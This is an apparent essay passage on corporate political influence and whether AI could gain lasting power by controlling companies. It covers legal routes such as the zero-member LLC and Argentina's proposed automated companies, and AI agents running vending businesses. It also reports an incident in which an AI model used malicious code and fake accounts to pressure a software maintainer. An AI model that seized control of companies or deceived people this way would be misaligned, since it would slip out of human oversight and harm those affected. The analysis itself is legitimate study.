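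Santa Clara gave corporations a defense against laws that singled them out, but no new role in elections. How well this defense worked depended on the judges, who for several decades used the Fourteenth Amendment to strike down economic regulations, including some limits on working hours. In 1937 the Supreme Court began letting most such laws stand.

Congress restricted corporate money in elections in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1905, investigators in New York revealed that large life insurers had secretly given policyholders' money to Republican presidential campaigns. In 1907, the Tillman Act banned corporations from contributing to federal campaigns. Enforcement was weak for decades, and some companies got around the law by paying bonuses that executives then donated. In 1947, Congress also banned corporations and unions from spending their own money to support federal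 candidates.

The law became less restrictive of political spending in the 1970s. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress limit contributions to candidates, because large gifts can work like bribes, but struck down limits on what people spend independently of a candidate. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) gave corporations the right to spend money to influence referendums. Massachusetts had stopped a bank from campaigning against a proposed income tax, and the Court reasoned that an argument can be just as useful to voters when a company makes it.

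*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this right to elections for office. A corporation or union can now spend as much as it likes on advertisements for a candidate if it doesn't coordinate with the campaign. An appeals court ruling two months later led to *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on the same condition. Corporations still can't give money directly to federal candidates.

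Corporations now have far more freedom to spend on elections than they had in 1950, but less than in 1900, when federal law didn't restrict their political spending. Restrictions tightened in the first half of the twentieth century, but extrapolating from that trend would have given the wrong prediction for the second half.

Other countries have also reversed their policies on corporate donations. France banned corporate donations to parties and candidates in 1995, Canada did the same for federal politics in 2007, and Brazil's Supreme Court banned them in 2015. India removed its cap on corporate donations in 2017 and let companies give anonymously, but its Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 2024.

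### The money

In 1896, William McKinley's campaign manager, Mark Hanna, asked banks for 0.25% of their capital. Standard Oil gave $250,000. The campaign raised at least $3.5 million, roughly 0.02% of that year's GDP. The same share of GDP in 2024 would have been about $6 billion, several times what either presidential campaign raised.

Companies took longer to build permanent lobbying operations. Only 175 had registered lobbyists in Washington in 1971. Many more hired them after business lost a series of fights over pollution, workplace safety and consumer protection, and by 1982 almost 2,500 companies had them.

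OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, compiles figures on federal lobbying spending from disclosure reports going back to 1998. The figures include spending by unions, universities and charities, but business accounts for most of the total.

| Year | Lobbying spending | In 2025 dollars | Per $100,000 of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.45 billion | $2.9 billion | $16 |
| 2009 | $3.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $24 |
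| 2016 | $3.15 billion | $4.2 billion | $17 |
| 2024 | $4.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $17 |

Lobbying spending set a record in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Braseth noted in a 2025 newsletter from the same nonprofit that the 2024 total, adjusted for inflation, was already the highest since 2012. But the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) puts the inflation-adjusted record in 2009, a level that 2025 may only have matched. As a share of the economy, lobbying spending in 2025 was about the same as in 1998 and roughly a third lower than in 2009.

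These totals are approximate. The Washington Examiner points out that some spending appears in the reports twice. Also, people don't have to register if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client. Bloomberg Government puts the 2025 total at about $5.3 billion in its own count.

More spending also doesn't necessarily mean more power. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying filings on trade rose 42% from 2024 to 2025, and filings on taxes rose 20%, as the Trump administration kept changing tariffs and Congress passed a large tax law. A company that hires a lobbyist to seek relief from a new tariff may end the year with less influence than it started with. Some of the money also bought access to particular people. Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to the administration, took in $88.1 million in 2025, 3.5 times as much as in 2024.

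Outside spending on federal elections has grown much faster. Groups other than candidates and parties spent about $340 million in 2008, shortly before Citizens United, and about $4.5 billion in 2024, about nine times as much after inflation. But the largest super PAC donors are mostly very rich individuals. Big public companies have largely avoided donating, perhaps because they don't want to offend customers who support the other party. Cryptocurrency companies were an exception in 2024, and AI companies have since started donating too.

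Business far outspends the groups most likely to oppose it. In *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), the political scientist Lee Drutman calculates that corporations and their associations spend $34 on lobbying for every dollar that unions and public-interest groups spend together. Of the 100 organizations that spend the most, 95 represent business. Still, Drutman doubts that companies can simply buy the laws they want. They often lobby against each other, and having so many lobbyists involved makes it harder to change anything, which mainly helps whoever benefits from the existing rules.

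### Why companies don't spend more

If money bought policy cheaply, companies should be spending far more on politics. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examine this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* The federal government spent almost $2 trillion in 2000, while total spending on that year's federal elections was about $3 billion. Defense companies and their employees gave roughly $10 million, and the government awarded well over $100 billion in defense contracts. If those donations had secured even 1% of the contracts, they would have brought in about a hundred times what they cost.

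Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign contributions aren't investments. Individuals gave most of the money, usually in small amounts, and corporate committees typically gave candidates much less than the law allowed. They also reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. A legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained votes much better than contributions did.

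This is good evidence that companies can't routinely buy votes with campaign contributions. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, because a company may care most about a definition or an exemption that Congress never votes on separately. Congress temporarily cut taxes on companies' foreign profits in 2004, and Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) estimated that companies that had lobbied for the cut saved about $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it.

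The $220 estimate comes from a lobbying campaign that succeeded. Many campaigns fail and return nothing, so a company can't expect $220 for the next dollar it spends on lobbying. But an occasional return that large would explain why companies keep lobbying even if they usually lose.

### A century of growing companies

The case for a long upward trend is strongest for economic size. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitized US tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. For each year, the tax authorities had published how many corporations fell into each size range and how much those corporations owned or earned. Kwon and colleagues used these ranges to estimate the share belonging to the largest 1%:

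| Measure | Period | Top 1% at the start | Top 1% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 1918–1974 | 60% | 79% |
| Assets | 1931–2018 | 70% | 97% |
| Sales | 1959–2018 | 60% | 80% |

The largest 0.1% did even better, going from 47% of corporate assets in the early 1930s to 88% in 2018.

These percentages are hard to compare over time because the number of corporations has grown so much. There were about 463,000 in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% went from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Many tiny new companies could therefore raise the top share even if no large company had grown. But the upward trend remained when Kwon and colleagues compared the top 1% with the top 10%, and when they followed a fixed number of companies. In manufacturing, the 100 largest companies owned around 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

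Companies can gain a larger share of the national economy without gaining power over customers. If a national chain opens a store in a town that had only one grocer, national concentration rises but shoppers in the town have more choice. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales.

Size isn't a good measure of political influence either. From the 1930s to the 1970s, the top 1% of manufacturers increased their share of the sector's assets from 67% to 85%. Over much of the same period, American manufacturers faced strong unions, corporate tax rates of around 50% and a series of new regulators. Large companies became much more important to the economy while their political position got worse in many ways.

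Concentration may matter more to the corporate route because it leaves AI with fewer companies to win over. If the largest 0.1% of corporations own 88% of corporate assets, AI could gain a huge role in the economy by taking over decisions at about 6,000 companies rather than at millions of small businesses.

### Who gets the policies they want

The best-known attempt to measure effects on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how the outcome depended on support among people with middle incomes, support among people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

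| | Effect when estimated alone | Effect when estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seem to affect policy when the model includes only them, but the effect almost disappears once the model also includes the affluent and interest groups. If everyone else is neutral, increasing support among the affluent from 20% to 80% raises a policy's chance of adoption from about 18% to 45%.

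Gilens and Page estimated that business groups had an effect on policy of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for mass-membership groups such as unions. Business groups had more effect mostly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical dispute. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. Business groups' positions had almost no correlation with affluent people's opinions, so evidence that the rich get the policies they want doesn't show that corporations do.

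Bashir (2015) argues that the method can badly understate the influence of average citizens because the two income groups have such similar opinions that their effects are hard to separate. Bashir created artificial data with the same similarity, in which average citizens had a true effect of about 0.4. The method estimated their effect as essentially zero more than 20% of the time. The full model also explained less than 10% of the variation in policy outcomes, so factors outside the model account for most of it.

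Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used a simpler test. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, so the rich won 53% of the time, which isn't significantly different from 50%. The rich did have an advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the policies that only the rich favored and 26% of those that only the middle favored.

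Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, similarly found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that this isn't enough, because people who get what they want only when someone more powerful wants it too will lose once the two disagree. This reply seems right in principle, but it would be more convincing if the middle class lost more often when such disagreements happened.

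### A statistical trap

Gilens had an earlier method for separating the influence of rich and poor, which was to study only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, shows how this can make the poor look powerless even if they aren't. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four groups of policies:

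| Who likes them more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| The rich | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| The poor | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 40% | 35% |

Between the first two rows, and again between the last two, a 20-point increase in support from both groups goes with a 10-point increase in the share adopted. But if we put all four rows in order of support among the poor, the shares adopted are 35%, 45%, 25% and 35%, so the poor seem to have no influence. In order of support among the rich, they are 25%, 35%, 35% and 45%, so the rich seem to have a lot. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

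The illusion arises because policies that the rich like more pass more often overall. The rich might be causing that, but so might interest groups, billionaires or politicians' own opinions. Enns also shows that in simulations where the government listened only to the rich, the method still showed apparent influence for the poor even after correcting for the paradox, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Enns concludes that these data can't be used to determine which income group politicians follow, and extends the criticism to Gilens and Page's model, because its results depend heavily on how much survey error they assume.

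Enns then treats the public as a single group and estimates effects of 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. These figures are on a different scale from Gilens and Page's. The estimates for public opinion and business groups aren't statistically distinguishable. On this analysis, business has about as much influence as the entire public, but it doesn't dominate.

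We can learn little about the very rich from these studies. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In a blog exchange published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns and the blogger accept that surveys like these don't capture the very rich.

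A more basic problem is that all of these studies use data from 1981 to 2002. Even a perfect estimate for those years wouldn't show whether business had more influence then than in 1900 or 1950, or whether it has gained any since.

### Issues that nobody watches

Pollsters mostly ask about policies that people have heard of, but companies may be most successful at influencing policies that people haven't heard of. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares fights over hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters pay attention to them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power, because they understood the subject and politicians had little to gain by opposing them.

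Executive pay was different because voters became angry about it, which gave politicians a reason to act and made managers' expertise count for less. If Culpepper is right, a study of well-known issues will underestimate corporate influence, and a company can lose its power quickly when its business attracts wide news coverage.

Other evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Researchers who used Gilens's method in Norway and the Netherlands also found that policy followed the affluent. If Enns is right, they may have repeated the same statistical mistake. Otherwise, their results weaken the case for blaming campaign money, because Norwegian parties get most of their income from the state. Over several decades, taxes and benefits in rich democracies seem to have kept following the interests of the middle class, even as pre-tax incomes became more unequal.

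South Korea shows how economic importance can protect a company's leaders without any lobbying. Courts there convicted Lee Jae-yong, the heir to Samsung, of bribery in a scandal that also brought down the country's president. The government pardoned him in 2022 and said the country needed his help to overcome an economic crisis.

### When corporations lost

In 1935, Franklin Roosevelt's government proposed a bill to break up the holding companies that controlled much of the electricity industry. Members of Congress received a great many telegrams opposing it, and a Senate investigation found that a utility company had sent thousands of them in the names of people who had not agreed. Congress passed a somewhat weaker version of the bill, and over the following years regulators broke up many of the companies.

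The same year, Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, over strong opposition from business. Many business leaders then campaigned against Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. Corporations had plenty of money during the New Deal but lost because voters blamed them for the Depression.

David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes a similar cycle a generation later. Business lost many political fights in the late 1960s and early 1970s, organized in response, and was winning more of them by the end of the decade. Vogel argues that the public is more willing to regulate companies when the economy is doing well, because people worry less about losing jobs. If that holds for AI, a boom might make strict rules easier to pass, unless people think the boom depends on leaving AI unregulated.

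Individual companies have also lost positions that once looked permanent. In an online discussion of AI takeover, one reader pointed out that people used to worry about the railroads, Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and the grocery chain A&P much as they now worry about big technology companies. The reader thought that competition and innovation, rather than governments, usually solved the problem.

The record is mixed. The Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. Competition did more than government action to weaken IBM and A&P. By the time the government dropped its 1969 lawsuit against IBM in 1982, smaller computers were starting to threaten the company's position.

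These defeats often did little harm to the owners. John D. Rockefeller became even richer after the breakup of Standard Oil because he kept shares in all the pieces and their value rose. One of AT&T's former local companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Although individual giants fell, Kwon and colleagues found that the largest companies as a group kept growing relative to other companies.

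### What corporations can tell us about AI

The difference between one company and companies as a group matters a great deal for AI. If a rival overtakes a company that lets AI make most of its decisions, the rival will probably use AI in the same way. Competition could therefore replace every large company without returning any decisions to people. In the discussion about corporate giants, someone replied to the reader that AI might also want power for its own purposes, which would add a cause of growing corporate influence that didn't exist with Standard Oil.

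Corporate history could understate what AI can do in politics, because companies have always had to pay people to influence governments. A rule that costs a company $50,000 a year isn't worth fighting if a lobbyist charges $200,000. If AI could do the same work for $500, the company could contest every such rule in every state.

AI also makes it cheaper to imitate public support. In 2017, US regulators received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies had funded. AI could not yet write convincing letters that were all different. But officials may stop paying attention to comments once they know how little comments cost to produce, as senators did with the telegrams.

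The reversals may also be a poor guide to what people could do about AI. American workers in the 1930s could vote and go on strike, and in 1937 they forced General Motors to recognize their union by occupying its factories. Workers whom companies no longer need could still vote, but they couldn't put pressure on those companies by refusing to work.

Corporate history could overstate AI's political prospects, because much of a company's influence comes from the people connected to it. A senator listens to a carmaker partly because 5,000 of its workers live in the state. A company run entirely by AI would have no workers to bring to a hearing. It could still have human shareholders, suppliers and customers, but a politician who attacked it would anger fewer voters.

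An AI-run company's legal rights would be less secure too. In Citizens United, the Supreme Court described corporations as associations of citizens, which doesn't obviously cover a company without people. The reasoning in Bellotti is more favorable to AI because it depends more on what voters gain from hearing an argument than on who makes it. A court could build on that reasoning to protect political spending by an AI-run company, or it could decline to because every corporation in those cases had humans behind it.

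History doesn't show corporations steadily gaining political power, so it doesn't support a forecast that AI will gain power through such a trend. But AI systems working for companies could use the advantages corporations already have, even if corporate influence grows no further. Corporations got constitutional protections without an amendment that mentioned them, business outspends its usual opponents by a wide margin, and companies often win on technical questions that few voters follow.

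The rules that matter most for delegating decisions to AI may be of this technical kind. A proposal to let AI vote would be front-page news, but a change in how much checking a bank must do before it acts on an AI's advice might interest only banks and their lawyers. Culpepper's work suggests that companies would usually get their way on rules that draw so little attention, at least until something went badly wrong.

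Survey results might not show that anything had changed. If AI-run companies and the public agreed on nine policies out of ten, as the rich and the middle class do now, most people would keep getting most of what they wanted. To find out whether the public still had any power, we would have to look at who got their way when the two disagreed.

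## Whether an AI can own and run a company

An AI that sought lasting power through companies would need control of a company's money that humans couldn't easily take back, and it would need to run the company well enough to stay in business. Company law is technical, and few voters follow it. Some legal scholars think it already lets software control a company with no human owner. Argentina's government has proposed a legal category for companies that operate without human workers. But an AI may not need such a law if it can find a person willing to sign on its behalf.

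### What a company gives whoever controls it

An AI can't own a truck, but whoever makes the decisions for a company that owns one gets most of the practical benefits of owning it without personally owning anything.

A company also provides *limited liability*. If a company with $50,000 in assets causes $1 million in damage, the victims can usually collect only the $50,000. The owners lose what they invested but keep their other assets. Courts make exceptions, for example when an owner has used a company to commit fraud.

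Limited liability works reasonably well partly because, as Harari points out, human executives also want to stay out of jail. If an AI made the decision and no person knew about it, the $50,000 could be all anyone stands to lose.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might get control of a company in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners are called members. A contract called the operating agreement sets most of an LLC's internal rules. The method has four steps:

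1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. The person gives the company some money or other property.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members and the agreement still in place.

The algorithm controls the company, which is a legal person, without becoming a legal person itself. The company can own property and make contracts, and no human has the right to overrule the algorithm.

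Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. The paper also argued that they would probably be most successful in crime, because prison can't deter them. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they might not notice if no human controlled one.

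However, under a model statute that many American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. Bayern argues that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement can't change. Under Delaware's separate statute, an LLC with no members generally dissolves unless someone takes steps to continue it. But a member doesn't have to be human, so two companies could own each other and each have a member without any human members.

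In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading. Legislators wrote these statutes for businesses that people own, and judges may refuse to read them in a way that would have astonished those legislators. It is also unclear what legal force an operating agreement has once everyone who agreed to it has left the company.

No court seems to have settled the matter. Bayern's reading of the text looks defensible, but keeping a fortune in a company that depends on an untested loophole is risky, because one ruling against it could dissolve the company. LoPucki would reply that the company could move its registration first. States and countries compete for registration fees, so some government might always be willing to register the company.

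There are other obstacles. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, although an LLC doesn't need directors. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. And few founders have a reason to take the last step of resigning, because they would give up any profits.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

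Bayern looked for a gap in laws written for people, but Wyoming changed its law in 2021 specifically to accommodate software. It lets LLCs register as "algorithmically managed," though these companies still have members. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a broader category, which he calls non-human corporations. His proposal prompted Harari's warning about companies with no people behind them.

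Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law, and most of its provisions have nothing to do with AI. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new type of company as one run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional.

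The government's draft from the day before, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is less radical than that. It contains two separate arrangements. The first, the *automated company*, is any ordinary company that uses AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no human workers for its normal operations. The second is a new type of company modeled on the *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, in which people hold digital tokens instead of shares and software carries out many of the decisions. DAOs usually run on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers.

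| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Special requirement | "Automated" in its name and a declaration in its bylaws | Registration of the software that governs it |
| Owners | One or more persons, including companies | Token holders whose identity the system has checked |
| Legal representative | Depends on the type of company | At least one human |
| Who pays for damage the software causes | The company, from its own assets | The company, from its own assets |

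Neither arrangement makes an AI a legal person. Under the draft, a company exists when one or more persons commit to contributing to it, and the company has to list those persons. One company can be the sole owner of another, so the nearest human shareholder might be several companies away. But an AI couldn't be the shareholder at the top of the chain, and it couldn't buy a DAO's tokens in its own name.

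### Who would answer for the company

The DAO would also need a *promoter*, the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. Stanciuc reports that this human would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. In the draft, however, this liability covers only debts from setting up and registering the company. After registration, the company takes over these debts and the promoter is no longer liable for them. The definition of a promoter also uses only the word "person," which could allow another company to fill the role.

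If a registered DAO ran a lending service and a software error lost $5 million of its customers' money, the DAO would have to pay, but only from whatever it still owned. The promoter would owe nothing, and the human representative would be liable only if they had acted with intent to harm, abused the position, or broken the law, the bylaws or the company's instructions, so a representative who signed the papers without knowing what the software was doing might well owe nothing.

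The draft would strengthen courts' power to disregard a company's separate legal identity and make its owners or controllers pay. Courts could do this if someone had used that identity to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent. This would work against a person hiding behind an AI, but it wouldn't recover much if the AI had made the decisions and the owners had no money.

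Officials might also struggle to find out what had happened. They could ask a DAO for information, but they would need a court order to inspect any part of its software protected by intellectual property or trade secret law. However, a DAO that removed its system for identifying token holders would automatically dissolve once it registered the change.

### The argument in the Senate

The Senate's committee on general legislation began work on the bill on June 24, 2026. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented it with two other officials. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that one of the two, Paula Taddei Farfán, argued that the state should stop presuming it knows better than private individuals how to organize their businesses. Opponents raised worries about liability, money laundering and jobs, and the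 meeting ended without a committee report.

*Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger told the senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others. He may be right about accidents, since software that follows its rules every time could be more reliable than a tired manager. But safety also depends on what happens after something goes wrong. El Cronista asked who goes to prison, or who pays, if an AI commits fraud or bankrupts the company.

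The committee didn't meet on the bill again until August 11, when it heard twelve speakers. The Senate's own account, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, quotes several of them. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, agreed that the 1972 law needed changing but said the bill would turn companies into "a trap" that lets business owners avoid all responsibility. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, said the bill would keep and strengthen the country's protections against money laundering. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders would keep leaving for places like Delaware if Argentina didn't modernize. His warning supports LoPucki's point that governments compete to offer the rules companies want.

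At the next meeting, on August 19, the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that someone would have to take responsibility for each automated company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called this a radical change and quoted her as wanting control that was "concrete, physical, human."

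But Bullrich also said that the company's management should include at least one *legal* person able to control automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise describes a planned requirement that a human or legal person answer for the company. A legal person can be another company, so unless the final wording rules this out, one company could meet the requirement by appointing a second, which might have very few people in it.

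Other objections had little to do with AI. Officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill would interfere with provincial powers, as La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports. A separate proposal before the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

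iProfesional reported that the full Senate wouldn't take up the government's bill before the second week of September. It was still a bill on September 27, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) carried a news agency report in which experts called it a leap into the void.

Argentina's experience is a mildly encouraging sign for human control. The government was enthusiastic about companies without humans, but within three months of sending the bill it promised to put a responsible party back in, because lawyers and senators had raised ordinary objections. However, the proposal was unusually visible, since Milei had advertised it to the world and Harari had attacked it in print. A quieter amendment to the rules on who may manage a company might have met less resistance.

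### A company designed for AI to run

The A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, is a more careful attempt to fit AI into company law. *How to Count AIs* proposes it mainly to solve the problem of identifying AIs. In the paper's opening story, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AIs from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one made the decision.

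The paper argues that the law will need two kinds of identification for AIs. *Thin* identification connects an AI's action to a human who could be responsible for it. *Thick* identification sorts AIs into distinct, lasting units with stable goals. The law will need both because AIs will do many things that no human asked for or knew about, and penalties can influence an AI only if they fall on the right one.

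An A-corp would be a legal person that identifiable humans own and AIs run. The human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the company can't legally do anything without that certificate. The manager can pass limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend $500 a month on web hosting but not to take out a loan. If an A-corp's AI breaks into a network, investigators can trace the certificate back to the owner.

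The thick kind of identification is supposed to emerge without anyone deciding where one AI ends and another begins. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared its certificate with AIs that had different goals might lose the money, so it would choose its subordinates carefully and check their work. A-corps that did this badly would go broke, and the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals. They would avoid breaking the law if fines cost them money they wanted to use.

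The paper predicts that too few companies will adopt this voluntarily, so it also proposes a public registry and legal mandates. It discusses the objection that A-corps could hasten gradual disempowerment by making it normal for AI to run companies. Human ownership is the proposal's main protection against this.

That protection conflicts somewhat with the argument about incentives. Suppose an A-corp could make $100,000 from a fraud, with a 50% chance of a $300,000 fine. On average, the company would lose $50,000. An AI that can spend the company's money on its own goals therefore has a good reason not to commit the fraud. But if the owner takes all the profits and the AI cares only about signing up as many customers as possible, the fine may hardly deter it as long as the company survives. Letting an AI use more of the company's money for its own goals makes fines more effective, but it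 also gives the AI control of more wealth.

The A-corp would still improve on the present in one respect, because AIs already act for companies and a registry with certificates would show people how much they do. Such records would make it much easier to track the share of corporate decisions that AI makes, as Kulveit and colleagues want to do.

### A person who will sign

An AI doesn't need a zero-member LLC or an A-corp if a human is willing to help. The human can set up an ordinary company, open its bank account using their own passport, and sign whatever the AI asks them to sign. In most places this is legal as long as the business itself is legal, because people are free to follow advice from software, even bad advice.

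An AI has already done something close to owning and running a company. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. The bot then promoted a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created, and its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. Truth Terminal couldn't legally own these assets. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the digital wallets and looked for a legal structure to hold the money for it.

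This arrangement is risky for the AI because the human legally owns everything. Suppose an AI pays someone $5,000 a month to hold an account with $200,000 in it. The person could take the money, which equals 40 months' pay, and the AI couldn't sue to get it back. If the AI divided the $200,000 among 20 people, each could steal only two months' pay, but any of the 20 might reveal the arrangement. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would remove this difficulty, because an AI that could own property wouldn't have to rely on anyone's loyalty.

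Argentina's draft prohibits front men, people who lend their name to a business that is really someone else's, and makes them liable without limit if the company can't pay. That might deter some helpers, but the authorities would have to identify them, and an owner who takes advice from an AI looks much the same from outside as one who takes orders from it. The United States has made this kind of checking harder. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to tell the government who really owns or controls them, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

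An AI might also invent supporters, although a fake account can't pass a bank's identity check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pose as several people and pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

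The most useful human helper for an AI may be one who doesn't know he is helping. The owner of a chain of laundromats might let an AI handle the leases, the payroll and the bank account. He believes he is using a tool, and he usually is. If the AI had goals of its own, he would be giving it a legal identity, a credit history and a representative who deals honestly with others. Denying AI legal personhood wouldn't affect this arrangement. He could take back control at any time, but he would do so only if he found a reason to.

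### Can AI run a business?

Legal control of a company would give an AI little power if the company went bankrupt. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents run businesses, has done much of the research on whether they can keep one solvent. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson, published a simulation called *Vending-Bench* in February 2025. In the simulation, an AI starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices over several simulated months.

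The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, the AI wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

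Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a day or so, it also insisted that it was a person who could deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

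These failures are now mostly out of date. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and they had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks when it lost money on sales became rare.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped much less. The chief executive approved lenient deals for customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The pair were about to agree to a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price when an employee pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. The shopkeeper also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

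People could still take the business away from the AI by lying. One employee persuaded it that a vote had chosen a new chief executive. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving everything away. They then used forged board documents to get around the AI chief executive that Andon Labs had added, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. An AI that believes forged documents this easily would have trouble keeping control of a company, even if the law let it own one.

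Newer models did much better in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, the AI runs the business for a year and has to deal with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned its $500 into an average of about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current ones could do.

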